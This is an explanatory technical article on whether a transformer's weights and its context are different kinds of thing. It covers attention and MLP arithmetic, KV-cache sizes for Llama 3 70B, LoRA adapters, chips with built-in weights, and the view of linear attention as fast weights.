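# Are model weights and context different kinds of thing in a transformer?

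## What weights, activations and context are

A transformer is a neural network that takes a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns a probability to each possible next token. Common large language models, such as GPT, Gemini and Llama, are decoder-only transformers, in which the computation at each token can use earlier tokens but not later ones. The model's weights and context determine its output. The weights, or parameters, are the entries of the model's matrices. Training sets them, and they normally stay fixed while people use the model. The context is all the tokens the model has received or produced so far in one run, including those from a system prompt, a user, a retrieved document or the model's own answer.

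Researchers disagree, mostly in passing, about how fundamental the difference between weights and context is. Chan, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers generalize differently from information stored in context vs weights*, refer to "two fundamentally different kinds of information". Han, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Remember*, a survey of memory in language models, group the weights with the temporary numbers a model computes from its prompt as "parametric memory", and contrast both with text in outside databases. The two papers draw different boundaries, and tracing what produced each number in the computation helps show where each one lies.

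### From one token to the next

Take the prompt "The angler sat on the bank", suppose that each word is one token, and follow the last of them.

The text first passes through a tokeniser, a program that runs before the network and replaces raw text with entries from a finite vocabulary (Cui, Wei and He, 2026, *Position*). "Bank" becomes a whole number, its place in that vocabulary. This step doesn't use the model's weights.

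The number then picks one vector out of the embedding table E, which holds a vector of d numbers for every vocabulary entry. The model adds a second vector for the position i:

$$x_i^0 = E[t_i] + P[i]$$

*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) specifies both tables as trainable. Other designs compute the position vector with a fixed formula or introduce position later, inside attention. Either way, the prompt has so far only selected an entry. The numbers in that entry are weights copied from a table, and they would be the same if the sentence were "The cashier worked at the bank".

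A stack of L blocks follows, each with an attention stage and an MLP (feed-forward) layer. Each stage adds its output to the vector it started from. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, call this running sum the residual stream. Inside one attention head, learned matrices turn each vector into a query, a key and a value, and the head then combines values from position i and the positions before it:

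$$q_i = W_Q x_i,\qquad k_j = W_K x_j,\qquad v_j = W_V x_j$$

$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d_h})}{\sum_{m \le i}\exp(q_i \cdot k_m/\sqrt{d_h})},\qquad \mathrm{Attn}(x_i) = W_O \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, v_j$$

Here d_h is the length of a key vector, and W_O brings the result back to the size of x. This description omits normalisation steps, which have a few learned numbers of their own. *Transformer Explainer* (2024), a teaching tool, explains in plain language that the current token's query identifies the earlier tokens with the most similar keys, and the values of those tokens carry information to the current one. A block has many heads, each with its own matrices, and sums their outputs.

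Training fixed W_Q, W_K, W_V and W_O, but the model computes the coefficients a_ij afresh for every pair of tokens. These coefficients are therefore activations in the vocabulary used here, although many papers call them "attention weights". In the example, a large coefficient between "bank" and "angler" would add information about the angler to the vector for "bank". After that, the vector would differ from the one for "bank" in the cashier sentence.

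The MLP layer then works on each position separately. In the notation of *GKnow* (2026), a study of gender bias inside language models, it is

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = W_2\,\sigma(W_1 x)$$

where σ is a fixed nonlinear function that acts on each entry. In the original design these two matrices hold 8d² numbers between them, against 4d² for the attention matrices of the same block, which is how Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, arrive at two-thirds of a transformer's parameters for the MLP layers. No other token appears in the formula. Other tokens have already entered through x, though, and Geva and colleagues accordingly treat x as standing for a whole stretch of text. For the sentence "I love dogs" they compute three values of a single MLP unit, one for "I", one for "I love" and one for "I love dogs", all with the same weights.

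After the last block a further learned matrix U, the unembedding, converts the vector at the final position into a score for each vocabulary entry, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p = \mathrm{softmax}(U x_n^L)$$

A decoding rule then picks a token, for instance the most likely one. The rule is neither weight nor context, and Cui and colleagues treat it as a separate part of the system. The chosen token, say "and", is added to the end of the sequence, and the procedure repeats with the longer sequence, as the textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) describes. So the weights help determine part of the context. *Context windows*, a documentation page from Claude's developer Anthropic, counts the response as part of the window for this reason. If the sequence outgrows the window, another program selects which tokens go in, often by summarising the older ones.

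Sorted by where they come from, the numbers are these:

| Step | From training | From the input | From both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokenising | none | token numbers | none |
| Embedding | E, and usually P | the choice of entries | the first vectors x⁰ |
| Attention | W_Q, W_K, W_V, W_O | nothing new | queries, keys, values, a_ij, the output |
| MLP | W_1, W_2 | nothing new | σ(W_1x), the output |
| Unembedding | U | nothing new | the probabilities p |
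| Appending | none | nothing new | the next token, which becomes input |

Cui and colleagues describe a trained transformer as a fixed function from a window of tokens to a probability distribution. In this description, the weights are the function and the context is its argument, which is a clear difference in kind. That distinction assumes the weights are held fixed. One can also write the model as a function of two arguments, f(θ, c), where θ is the weights and c is the context, and this formula alone gives neither a special status.

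### Activations as a third item

Below the embedding row, the table's input column has nothing new in it. The second block and all later blocks receive activations rather than tokens. These are the intermediate numbers in the right-hand column, and they already depend on both the weights and the input.

The same goes for the numbers that a model keeps for reuse. The key of "angler" in block 20 doesn't depend on later tokens, so the model stores it, along with the value, in the KV cache instead of recomputing it. *Key, Value, Compress* (Javidnia, Darvish Rouhani and Koushanfar, 2025) describes how the model processes the prompt and sets up the cache for every layer in a "prefill" stage, then adds entries for each new token in the decoding stage. The model doesn't store queries, because it uses each token's query only when processing that token. The cached key in block 20 is W_K times a vector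 that has been through nineteen blocks of weights, so the contents of the KV cache depend on the weights as well as the context.

Weights and context jointly determine a model's activations, so it is hard to isolate the effect of either. In *When Thoughts Become Memory*, Chlon and Huang (2026) measure how a passage of context affects predictions by deleting it and comparing the results. They explain that blocking attention to the passage's own cache entries would not be enough, because later entries "have already absorbed the span". Those later entries must also be discarded and recomputed from the shortened text. The activations also depend on the weights. In one experiment in *Complementary Roles of Activation and Parametric Memory in Few-Shot Learning*, Niu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) train a model on a set of examples and then supply the same examples as context. They note that the resulting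 activations may differ from those the original weights produced for the same text.

The model can rebuild everything in its cache from the weights and the tokens. Activations therefore add no information to those two sources, which is a good reason to keep speaking of two. Activations still need to be compared separately, because a layer in the middle of the network receives the prompt only in processed form, and a claim that holds for tokens, such as "anyone can read them", may not hold for the vectors computed from them.

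Much of the confusion over terms comes from how people classify this third item. Niu and colleagues distinguish "activation memory", by which they mean the KV cache, from "parametric memory" in updated weights. Han and colleagues count the cache as parametric, as does an earlier survey, *From Human Memory to AI Memory* (2025), which describes the KV cache as temporary storage "in parametric forms". *MemOS* (2025), a design for software that manages a model's memory, has three types of memory: plaintext, activation and parametric, and can convert one into another. This three-way division fits the forward pass best. The broad "parametric" category is awkward because, by Han and colleagues' own account, it covers everything from a cache that lasts one session to a permanent edit of the weights.

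### Changing the weights, or only the input

Chlon and Huang compare the two basic ways to make a trained model take account of new data. In the first, the model computes a temporary memory from the data (for a transformer, the KV cache) and answers with access to that memory, while the weights θ₀ stay unchanged. In the second, training on the data replaces θ₀ with new weights, and the model answers with an empty context.

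The second way is fine-tuning, which Anthropic defines as further training of a pretrained language model on additional data. The training procedure calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the model's error on the new examples, adjusts the weights slightly to reduce that error, and repeats. Full fine-tuning can change every matrix in the table above.

LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, is a cheaper variant. It freezes the original matrix W and trains a small addition to it:

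$$W' = W + BA$$

B has r columns and A has r rows, where r is small. If W is 4,096 by 4,096 and r is 8, the adapter (the pair B and A) has 65,536 numbers, compared with almost 16.8 million in W. An operator can store the adapter separately, attach it and remove it. *MemOS* uses such adapters as plug-in modules for specialist knowledge, such as law or medicine.

The first way is in-context learning, which is improvement at a task from examples or information in the context, with the weights unchanged. The term goes back to Brown and colleagues, who introduced GPT-3 in 2020. *Nested Learning* (2025) reports their definition as the model using knowledge from pretraining to infer and perform a new task from its context alone. *Nested Learning* adopts a wider definition, any ability to adapt to and learn from a given context, which covers other architectures too. *Learning without training* (Dherin,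 Munn and colleagues, 2025) stresses that the examples may contain patterns that were absent from the training data. The older definition has the advantage of mentioning pretraining, since a context has no effect unless some set of weights processes it.

### What the weights hold during in-context learning

In-weights learning, the counterpart of in-context learning, is learning that training stores in the weights, so that it is available even when the context is empty. The term can be misread as covering everything the weights contain. In *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022) tested for both kinds of learning. They trained transformers on sequences of eight handwritten characters with their labels, followed by a ninth character to label. To test in-weights learning, they chose a final character that was not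 among the eight and kept its label from training, so the answer could only come from the weights (chance accuracy was about 1 in 1,600). To test in-context learning, they used two characters that were not in the training data, with four examples of each, and randomly assigned them the labels 0 and 1 in each sequence, so the answer could only come from the context (chance accuracy was 1 in 2).

In most of these experiments, a model that did better on one test did worse on the other. A single model did well on both only when some characters were far more frequent in training than others, roughly as words are in natural language. *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (2026) uses a similar pair of tests, with pairs of tokens instead of images. *Toward Understanding In-context vs. In-weight Learning* (Chan, Chen and colleagues, 2024) models the two kinds of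 learning as separate predictors, with a gate that chooses between them.

A gate is a reasonable picture of where the answer comes from but a poor one of where the information comes from. In the in-context test, the context supplies the label, but the ability to tell that the ninth character matches the third is in the weights. *Breaking through the Learning Plateaus of In-context Learning in Transformer* (Fu, Yang and colleagues, 2024) uses a task that separates these two contributions. The model gets pictures of simple objects that differ in six properties, such as colour and shape, along with labels that follow just one of the properties. The same picture can have label 1 in a sequence that goes by colour, because the object is green, and label 3 in a sequence that goes by shape, because it is a cube. The model can tell which property counts only from the context, but it relies on its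 weights to recognise green or a cube.

Fu and colleagues call these the context component and the weights component. They note that the split is conceptual rather than physical; the context component also depends on the weights. To measure the weights component, they removed the context examples and trained a small linear classifier to recover the six properties from the model's activations. Models that scored badly after 50 rounds of training had also gone through longer stretches without improving at in-context learning, and the relation was close to linear. This is only a correlation, but three methods for strengthening the weights component all shortened the delay. Fu and colleagues use "in-weights learning" to mean regular supervised learning, which is one way of tackling a task. Every way of tackling it, including in-context learning, uses information in the weights.

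### Four senses of "distinct"

Asking whether weights and context are distinct can mean at least four things.

*Origin* is where the numbers come from. Weights come from training on a large body of text. Context comes from whoever wrote the prompt, retrieved documents and the model's own earlier output. Activations are computed from the weights and the context.

*Role* is what the numbers do in the arithmetic. Weights and activations seem to have distinct roles in the product W_K x, where the weights form a matrix and the activations form the vector it multiplies. The distinction is less clear in the product q · k, where both factors are activations and a stored key somewhat resembles a row of a weight matrix.

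*Scope* is how long a change lasts and whom it affects. Fine-tuning a model affects everyone who uses the new weights until someone replaces those weights. A sentence in a user's prompt affects the runs that include it.

*Reach* is what a change can bring about: whether some alteration of the weights produces behaviour that no prompt could produce, or the reverse.

The same object can count as a weight by one criterion and as context by another. A soft prompt is a set of vectors learned by gradient descent and placed where the vectors of prompt tokens would go, so it belongs with the weights by origin but with the context by role. A LoRA adapter is a weight by both origin and role, yet an operator can attach it for only one customer's requests, while a system prompt, which is context, may go to every user of a product. The two positions from the start of this section could both be right,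 because they use different criteria. Chan and colleagues separate what a model acquired in training from what it receives during use, which is a distinction of origin. Han and colleagues group together whatever takes part in the model's internal computation, which is closer to role.

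## Where weights and context are stored on the machine

Most language models run on graphics processing units (GPUs), which keep weights and context in the same place. A GPU has a large main memory and some smaller, faster memory beside its arithmetic circuits. The weights and the KV cache are both stored in the main memory as arrays of numbers, commonly 16 bits each. To produce a token, the GPU fetches pieces of both, and the same circuits multiply and add them. A slide in Eyuboglu's Stanford talk, *Lightweight and general-purpose language model memories via self-study*, shows a single GPU memory holding the model's weights and four users' caches. Steiger writes in *The GPU Memory Wall in LLM Serving* that the cache and the weights compete directly for this memory.

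The two arrays differ in how the machine uses them. While people use the model, the GPU only reads the weights, and all the requests it is processing share one copy. It writes new entries to the cache with every token, and normally keeps a separate cache for each conversation.

### How large each array is

Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model is a convenient example because its design is public. At two bytes (16 bits) per parameter, the weights should take up about 140 GB, and the copy of the files at *Llama 3 1 70B Instruct* totals 141.1 GB.

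The size of the cache depends on the architecture. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives the model 80 layers, each with 8 key-value heads, and a configuration file on the model-sharing site Hugging Face gives each head's vectors a length of 128. Every token needs one key and one value per head in every layer, so the cache for a token takes

$$2 \times 80 \times 8 \times 128 \times 2\ \text{bytes} = 327{,}680\ \text{bytes}$$

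The first 2 counts the key and the value, and the last 2 is the number of bytes used to store each number. A conversation that fills the model's limit of 131,072 tokens needs 42.9 GB. Four such conversations need 172 GB, which is more than the model needs. The context takes up as much memory as the model at about 430,000 tokens in total across all conversations.

Llama 3's tokeniser averages 3.94 characters per token on a sample of English, so the same 131,072 tokens take up only about half a megabyte as text. The cache is some 80,000 times larger because it stores what 80 layers of weights computed from that text.

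Published figures for this cache differ. *KV Cache Sizing*, documentation from the storage company MinIO, gives 40 GiB (42.9 GB) by the same calculation. NVIDIA's *Accelerate Large-Scale LLM Inference and KV Cache Offload with CPU-GPU Memory Sharing* gives "about 40 GB", which is probably the same number with GiB written as GB. Eyuboglu's slide and *Cartridges* (Eyuboglu, Ehrlich and colleagues, 2025) both give about 84 GB for 128,000 tokens, or roughly 656,000 bytes a token, which is twice what the architecture requires. The paper specifies 16-bit precision, so 32-bit storage, which would double the total, should not be the reason. Someone may have counted the factor of two for keys and values twice, though this is a guess. With the larger figure, two full conversations would take up more memory than the model, rather than four.

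The ratio also depends heavily on whether attention heads share keys and values. The model has 64 heads, and each group of eight shares one set. If every head had its own set, the keys and values for a full conversation would take up 344 GB, more than twice the size of the weights.

The growing KV cache can exhaust the memory of a small machine. *KV Cache Compression and Its Infra Problems* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes running Qwen3-32B, a 32-billion-parameter model, on a 24 GB GPU with its weights compressed to 4 bits each. The model starts normally but crashes after generating roughly 24,000 tokens, because the cache has filled the memory the weights left free.

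### Why batching helps with weights and not with caches

A GPU can multiply numbers much faster than it can fetch them from main memory, so serving software reuses each fetch as much as possible. It does this by batching, which means advancing many conversations by one token at the same time. The GPU fetches a matrix such as W_K once and multiplies it by the current vector from every conversation in the batch. It can't reuse the caches this way, because a query is compared only with keys from its own conversation.

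If W is the size of the weights, B the number of conversations, n the length of each and c the cache per token, the GPU reads approximately this much for each new token:

$$\frac{W}{B} + c\,n$$

For the 70-billion-parameter model the formula gives:

| Conversations in the batch | Weights read per new token | Cache read, 4,096 tokens of context | Cache read, 131,072 tokens of context |
|---|---|---|---|
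| 1 | 141.1 GB | 1.3 GB | 42.9 GB |
| 8 | 17.6 GB | 1.3 GB | 42.9 GB |
| 64 | 2.2 GB | 1.3 GB | 42.9 GB |

With short contexts, the weights account for most memory reads until the batch is quite large, but with full contexts the cache accounts for most of them from a batch of four onwards. A larger batch can't reduce the cache reads per token, and memory would run out anyway, as the caches for 64 full conversations need 2.7 terabytes.

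Eyuboglu gives throughput figures for a smaller, 8-billion-parameter Llama model on one H100 GPU. The total is 10,000 tokens a second with 1,000 tokens of context per user, and 130 tokens a second with 128,000. Both parts of the formula contribute to this drop. The batch shrinks because the cache for 128,000 tokens takes about 17 GB, so an 80 GB H100 holding 16 GB of weights has room for only three such conversations, compared with hundreds of short ones. The GPU also has to read far more cache for each token it produces.

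### Context that many users share

Each conversation has a separate cache by default, but serving systems often depart from this. Doing so became easier after Kwon and colleagues introduced paged attention in 2023, along with the serving system vLLM. Earlier systems reserved one continuous stretch of memory for each request, large enough for the longest answer it might need. Paged attention uses a technique from operating systems that divides the memory into small blocks and keeps a list of which blocks each conversation uses. Mao and colleagues describe this as the practice in production systems in 2026, with about 16 tokens per block. For the 70-billion-parameter model, a block of that size is about 5 MB.

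Two conversations can then list the same block. Since later tokens don't affect earlier entries, prompts that start with the same 10,000 tokens have the same first 10,000 cache entries. Prefix caching keeps one copy of those entries. In his notes on KV caches, Lockwood gives the example of a chatbot whose operator puts the same system prompt before every query. For the 70-billion-parameter model, a 10,000-token system prompt takes 3.3 GB. A hundred simultaneous conversations would need 328 GB for separate copies, but they can all read the same copy. A specialized program could also fetch the shared entries once for the whole batch, as programs do with weights.

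The match has to start at the first token. A user's name at the top of the prompt changes every later cache entry, even where the words are the same. Lockwood lists research systems that loosen this requirement by rewriting prompts to resemble cached ones, and he notes that more aggressive rewriting lowers output quality. He also mentions DroidSpeak, from Microsoft Research, which reuses a cache across fine-tuned variants of a model, so one set of weights computes the cache and a slightly different set reads it.

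Caches can be stored outside the GPU. Baseten's *5.3 Caching*, a chapter in a vendor's book, lists four places to keep them: the GPU's own memory, the host computer's main memory, a local solid-state drive and a networked one. A local drive delivers 5 to 10 GB a second, so the cache of a full conversation would take four to nine seconds to reload. An operator will accept the wait if recomputing the cache would cost more. NVIDIA suggests that providers can pass the savings on as discounts for prompts that include cached tokens. Lockwood points out, though, that the entries have to be in GPU memory during generation.

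A system prompt's cache can sit on a disk between runs, and the machine can load it, leave it unchanged and use it for every customer, as it does with the weights. Eyuboglu and colleagues load caches that they trained by gradient descent, which existing servers can manage like any other caches. Weights can also be stored partly outside the GPU's memory. NVIDIA's GH200 has 96 GB of GPU memory, which is too little for a 141 GB model, so NVIDIA shows how to let the GPU read part of the model from the host's 480 GB of memory.

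Cache entries, unlike weights, are stored in token order, so software can find and delete those for a particular word, although the word's influence on later entries remains. No block of W_K contains the entries for one training document. Deleting cache entries doesn't always free memory, because the system can release a block only when it is empty. In an example from Mao and colleagues, a method deletes 14,400 of 16,000 tokens, but the remaining 1,600 are spread over about 1,000 blocks. Their own method, TriAttention, moves the surviving entries together about every 128 tokens so that whole blocks become free.

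### Weights that one customer uses

A LoRA adapter departs from the default in the opposite direction. An operator with a hundred customers, each with a fine-tuned version of the same model, could load a hundred models at 141 GB each. It's much cheaper to load the original once and keep the small matrices A and B separately for each customer. For customer u, the layer computes

$$y = Wx + B_u(A_u x)$$

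The GPU fetches W once to compute Wx for the whole batch, then fetches A_u and B_u for each customer and adds the correction. The memory traffic from reading adapter weights therefore grows with batch size, much as it does for a cache, unless several requests in the batch use the same adapter.

The adapter and the cache can also be similar in size. Suppose the adapter has rank 8 and covers the query and output matrices in all 80 layers of the 70-billion-parameter model. Each matrix is 8,192 by 8,192, so the adapter has about 21 million numbers and takes 41.9 MB at 16 bits. The cache for 128 tokens, roughly a paragraph of text, takes the same amount of memory. Unlike the cache, the adapter stays that size however long the conversation becomes.

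The operator can also add BA to W once and run the merged matrix. Apart from rounding, the outputs are the same as when the adapter is applied separately. Storing the matrices separately let the operator limit the adapter to certain requests, but every request that uses the merged copy gets the change. Nothing in memory marks which part of each merged number came from the adapter.

### Weights fixed in silicon

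On some chips, weights and cache are stored in physically different places. Taalas makes chips with a particular model's weights built into the circuits. *The path to ubiquitous AI*, by the company's founder, Bajic, presents the first of these chips, the HC1, which runs the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1.

The Next Platform's *Taalas Etches AI Models Onto Transistors To Rocket Boost Inference* (2026) describes the layout of Taalas's chip. The weights are in mask ROM, a type of memory that is written during manufacture and cannot be changed afterwards. The KV cache is next to it in SRAM, which is rewritable. Bajic says one transistor can both store a weight and multiply by it, but he is keeping the circuit secret. A finished chip runs only the model it was made for. According to SiliconANGLE's *AMD acquires Taalas to hardwire AI models into silicon* (2026), the company can produce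 a chip for another model by changing two of the design's more than 100 layers, which it estimates takes about two months.

The chip also doesn't need to batch requests to share weight fetches, because it doesn't fetch weights from a separate memory. The Next Platform reports that it can answer quickly without batching. By Taalas's own measurements, the HC1 produces about 17,000 tokens a second for one user. Bajic acknowledges that, with its weights compressed to a mixture of 3 and 6 bits, the model gives somewhat worse results than it does on a GPU.

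Chips with built-in weights also separate the arithmetic physically, at least in part. A circuit with a weight built into it can compute W_K x because W_K is known when the chip is made, but computing q · k requires a multiplier that accepts two changing inputs, since both vectors depend on the prompt. A GPU uses the same circuits for both calculations.

The HC1 separates numbers fixed at manufacture from numbers that can change, which isn't quite the same as separating weights from context. LoRA adapters are products of training, but the chip keeps them in SRAM with the cache because they have to be replaceable.

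This makes storage a poor test for a difference in kind. Llama 3.1 8B is the same model on a GPU and on an HC1, apart from the HC1's coarser weights, and its prompt plays the same role in the computation on both. Whether data is read-only is also a poor test. A GPU used for training overwrites the weight arrays at every step, and serving software could do the same if programmed to. A shared prefix is as read-only as the weights while it is in use.

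Hardware does affect scope. A change that everyone needs takes little memory per user when it is kept in the weights or in a shared prefix, while long private contexts take a lot. These memory demands give operators good reasons to treat weights and context differently, but they vary with the design, as the eightfold saving from shared keys and values shows.

Any server can rebuild a lost cache from the tokens and the weights, and Lockwood notes that vLLM's developers are adding a way to recompute only the missing parts. But it can't rebuild lost weights from the tokens and the cache, so the operator needs another copy or another training run.

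## How context acts as weights, and weights as stored context

Where a number is stored doesn't determine how the model uses it in a calculation. In a simplified form of attention, for example, the keys and values of a prompt add up to a matrix, and the model multiplies queries by that matrix just as it multiplies other vectors by trained weights.

### The matrix that a prompt produces

Linear attention is attention without the softmax. Each earlier value counts in proportion to the dot product of its key with the current query, which allows a regrouping of the sum:

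$$\sum_{j \le i} v_j\,(k_j \cdot q_i) = \Big(\sum_{j \le i} v_j k_j^\top\Big)\, q_i = S_i\, q_i$$

The outer product of the value v_j and the key k_j is a matrix whose entry in row a and column b is the a-th number in v_j times the b-th number in k_j. Each new token adds one such matrix to the running total S, making a rank-one update. The model can then discard the token's key and value, because later queries need only S.

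Suppose that a prompt has two tokens, with keys k₁ = (1, 0) and k₂ = (0, 1) and values v₁ = (2, 1) and v₂ = (0, 3). Then

$$S = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 3 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 1 & 3 \end{pmatrix}$$

The query q = (1, 0) matches the first key, and Sq is the first value, (2, 1). A trained layer with the weight matrix S would give the same output for this and every other input. You can't tell from the four numbers in S whether they came from a prompt or from training.

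In 2020, Katharopoulos and colleagues built the linear transformer on this regrouping. It passes keys and queries through a fixed function φ that keeps all the coefficients positive, and divides the result by the sum of the coefficients, so the output is still a weighted average of values. *Fast weight programming and linear transformers* (Irie and Gershman, 2025) reports that later models drop the division without harm.

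### Fast weights before the transformer

A matrix like S, which acts as a layer's weights but is computed from the input during the run, is a set of fast weights. Irie and Gershman trace the idea to complaints in the early 1980s that artificial networks had fixed weights after training. In 1987 Hinton and Plaut described a network whose effective weights were the sum of two sets, one learning quickly and the other slowly. But the same gradient descent procedure trained both sets, with only the learning rate differing, and no part of the network determined what to write into the fast set.

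Schmidhuber added that part in 1991 and 1992. In his design, a "slow" network, trained in the ordinary way, computes changes to the weights of a second, "fast" network at every step of the input. Computing each weight's change separately would take a million outputs for a layer of 1,000 by 1,000 weights, so Schmidhuber had the slow network produce two vectors, 2,000 numbers in all, and used their outer product as the change. Earlier associative memories had also stored pairs of patterns as outer products, but their designers chose the patterns in advance, whereas the slow network learns what to store.

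This is nearly the same computation as linear attention. Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber (2021) show in *Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers* that the two systems of equations match, apart from the division by the sum of coefficients. In their terms, W_K, W_V and W_Q make up the slow network, and S is the fast one.

The comparison also exposed a weakness. Purely additive writing can't correct anything. If a third token arrives with the key (1, 0) and the value (4, 4), the query (1, 0) will return (6, 5), the sum of the old value and the new one. Schlag and colleagues replaced the additive rule with the delta rule, which Widrow and Hoff had published in 1960 (φ is left out here):

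$$S_i = S_{i-1} + \beta_i\,(v_i - S_{i-1}k_i)\,k_i^\top$$

The model first looks up the value S currently returns for the new key, which is (2, 1), and writes only the difference between the new value and the old one. With β = 1, the query (1, 0) now returns (4, 4), and the second column of S doesn't change. The slow weights compute β from the current token, so the model can learn when to overwrite a stored value and when to keep it.

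The delta rule is also one step of gradient descent on the squared error ½‖v − Sk‖², with β as the learning rate. The prompt therefore changes S by the same kind of step that training uses to change an ordinary weight matrix. Irie and Gershman fit several recent architectures into this scheme, including RetNet, Mamba2 and Gated DeltaNet, which differ mostly in how quickly old entries of S fade. Other designs run a full optimiser on some of their layers during use.

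### Softmax attention as a two-layer network

Standard transformers keep the softmax, and the regrouping then fails, because the softmax needs every token's score separately before it can normalise them. The prompt still supplies weights, but for a different network. Put the keys in the rows of a matrix K and the values in the columns of a matrix V, and compare attention with an MLP layer:

$$\mathrm{attention:}\;\; V\,\mathrm{softmax}(Kq) \qquad\qquad \mathrm{MLP:}\;\; W_2\,\sigma(W_1x)$$

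An attention head and an MLP layer both multiply by a matrix, apply a nonlinear function and multiply by a second matrix. In attention, each token is a hidden unit. A prompt of ten tokens gives a network with ten hidden units, and the eleventh token adds a row to the first matrix and a column to the second. The language model that Geva and colleagues studied has 4,096 hidden units in each MLP layer. An attention head would have the same number after 4,096 tokens, although its vectors would be shorter.

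The function in the middle matters a good deal. ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero and leaves the rest alone, was the choice in the original MLP layer. With the two keys and values from the example (and no division by √d_h), the results are:

| Query | No function (linear attention) | ReLU (MLP layer) | Softmax (standard attention) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (2, 1) | (2, 1) | (1.46, 1.54) |
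| (10, 0) | (20, 10) | (20, 10) | (2.00, 1.00) |
| (−1, 0) | (−2, −1) | (0, 0) | (0.54, 2.46) |

A longer query vector gives a proportionally larger output in the first two columns. With the softmax, it sharpens the selection, but the output is still an average of the stored values. A poorly matched query, like the one in the last row, gives an output of zero from the ReLU layer, whereas the softmax still returns an average of the stored values because its weights always sum to one.

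### MLP layers as attention over trained entries

Weights can also be seen as stored context. In an MLP layer, the rows of W_1 are keys and the columns of W_2 are values, so the layer is attention over a fixed list of entries, learned in training and the same for every prompt. Geva and colleagues point out that the layer differs formally from a standard key-value memory only in lacking a softmax.

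Sukhbaatar, Grave and colleagues (2019), in *Augmenting Self-attention with Persistent Memory*, used this resemblance to build a transformer with no MLP layers. They added trained keys and values, 1,024 or 2,048 per layer, to those that each attention head computes from the context, and put all of them under a single softmax. Attention handles the trained entries like tokens, except that they have no position in the sequence. On enwik8, a test of predicting Wikipedia text character by character, a model of this kind with 114 million parameters scored 0.98 bits per character, the same as an ordinary transformer with 209 million. The design also did better than a slightly larger Transformer-XL at predicting words, with a perplexity (a measure of prediction error) of 20.6 against 24.0.

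The paper's variants are more informative than its scores. Without the trained entries, the model did poorly, even though it still had 38 million parameters in its attention matrices. It did worse with separate softmaxes for context and trained entries than with a single one. Reserving half of the heads for each kind of entry didn't work well either. So these models benefited from having trained entries and context entries compete directly, and an architecture doesn't need to give the two different roles. The trained entries are still weights by origin, and also by scope, since they are the same in every run.

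Sukhbaatar and colleagues trained a new architecture from scratch, so their result doesn't establish that the MLP layers of an ordinary transformer hold anything like memories. Testing that requires looking at which inputs activate the keys in those layers.

### Reading the entries

Geva and colleagues did this with a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia articles. They picked 160 keys at random, found the 25 stretches of training text that activated each key most strongly, and asked graduate students in language processing to look for patterns. The students found at least one pattern for every key, and 3.6 on average. Keys in the lower layers mostly responded to surface features, such as a text ending in "substitutes". Keys in the upper layers responded more to meaning. One in layer 13, for example, responded to unfinished time ranges like "between 3 pm and 7".

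The values were harder to interpret. If an entry worked like a line in a lookup table, its value would favour the word that came next in the text that best matched its key. Geva and colleagues converted each value into scores over the vocabulary and compared its top word with that next word. The two almost never agreed in layers 1 to 10, and agreement rose to only 3.5% in the upper layers, which is far above chance (0.0004%) but far below what a lookup table would give. A typical input also activated between 10% and 50% of the entries in a layer. In at least 68% of cases, the top word for the layer's combined output wasn't the top word of any single entry. Describing the layer as a memory fits the form of its computation well, but its output is usually a blend of hundreds of entries.

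Later research has mostly looked elsewhere for interpretable units. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to rebuild a layer's activations from a long list of vectors, using only a few at a time, in the hope that each vector will stand for one recognisable thing. Ye, Suzuki and colleagues (2025), in *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders*, checked whether this extra network does better than the MLP's own entries. These are some of their results for a middle layer of Google's Gemma-2-2B, with an untrained model for comparison:

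| Measure | MLP entries | Sparse autoencoder | Untrained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| How well a short description predicts when a unit is active | 0.710 | 0.782 | 0.679 |
| Accuracy of simple classifiers that use the units | 0.827 | 0.846 | 0.798 |
| Separating two correlated concepts | 0.041 | 0.170 | 0.004 |
| Splitting one concept over many units (lower is better) | 0.000 | 0.087 | 0.007 |

The MLP entries score close to the autoencoder, as the paper's title states. But on the first two measures the untrained model also scores close to it, despite having no stored memories, so those scores are weak evidence that either method finds what training stored. The autoencoder leads more clearly on the third measure, which the paper treats as unstable.

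One member of Ye's team also judged 50 units from each method without knowing which method they came from, and found no clear pattern in 36 of the MLP entries and 35 of the autoencoder units. The earlier study found a pattern in every key, but it used a different standard. Its graduate students only had to find something that recurred in three of 25 texts, while this judge had to put each unit as a whole into one category based on ten texts. The models also differ. In Gemma and Llama, the MLP layer has a third matrix, and each entry's coefficient is the product of two dot products, so each entry in effect has two keys, unlike a token in attention.

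Ye and colleagues also compared the MLP's values with the vectors of a transcoder, a relative of the autoencoder that learns to imitate the whole MLP layer. Only 5.7% of the values had a close match among the transcoder's vectors, and 41% had nothing similar. The transcoder may be breaking the entries down into simpler parts, or it may be producing parts that aren't in the layer, and they say they can't tell which from their analysis. Until that is settled, the list of keys and values correctly describes how the layer computes but may not reliably show what it has stored.

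### A trained layer as attention over its training data

Training offers another way to read weights as stored context, and this one is exact. Take any linear layer y = Wx and train it by gradient descent. The gradient of the loss with respect to W is the outer product of the gradient at the layer's output and the layer's input. So each training input x_t changes W by the outer product of x_t and an error signal e_t, which is the output gradient times minus the learning rate. After T inputs, starting from weights W₀,

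$$\begin{aligned} W &= W_0 + \sum_{t=1}^{T} e_t x_t^\top \\ Wx &= W_0x + \sum_{t=1}^{T} e_t\,(x_t^\top x) \\ &= W_0x + \mathrm{LinearAttention}(\mathrm{keys}\ x_t,\ \mathrm{values}\ e_t,\ \mathrm{query}\ x) \end{aligned}$$

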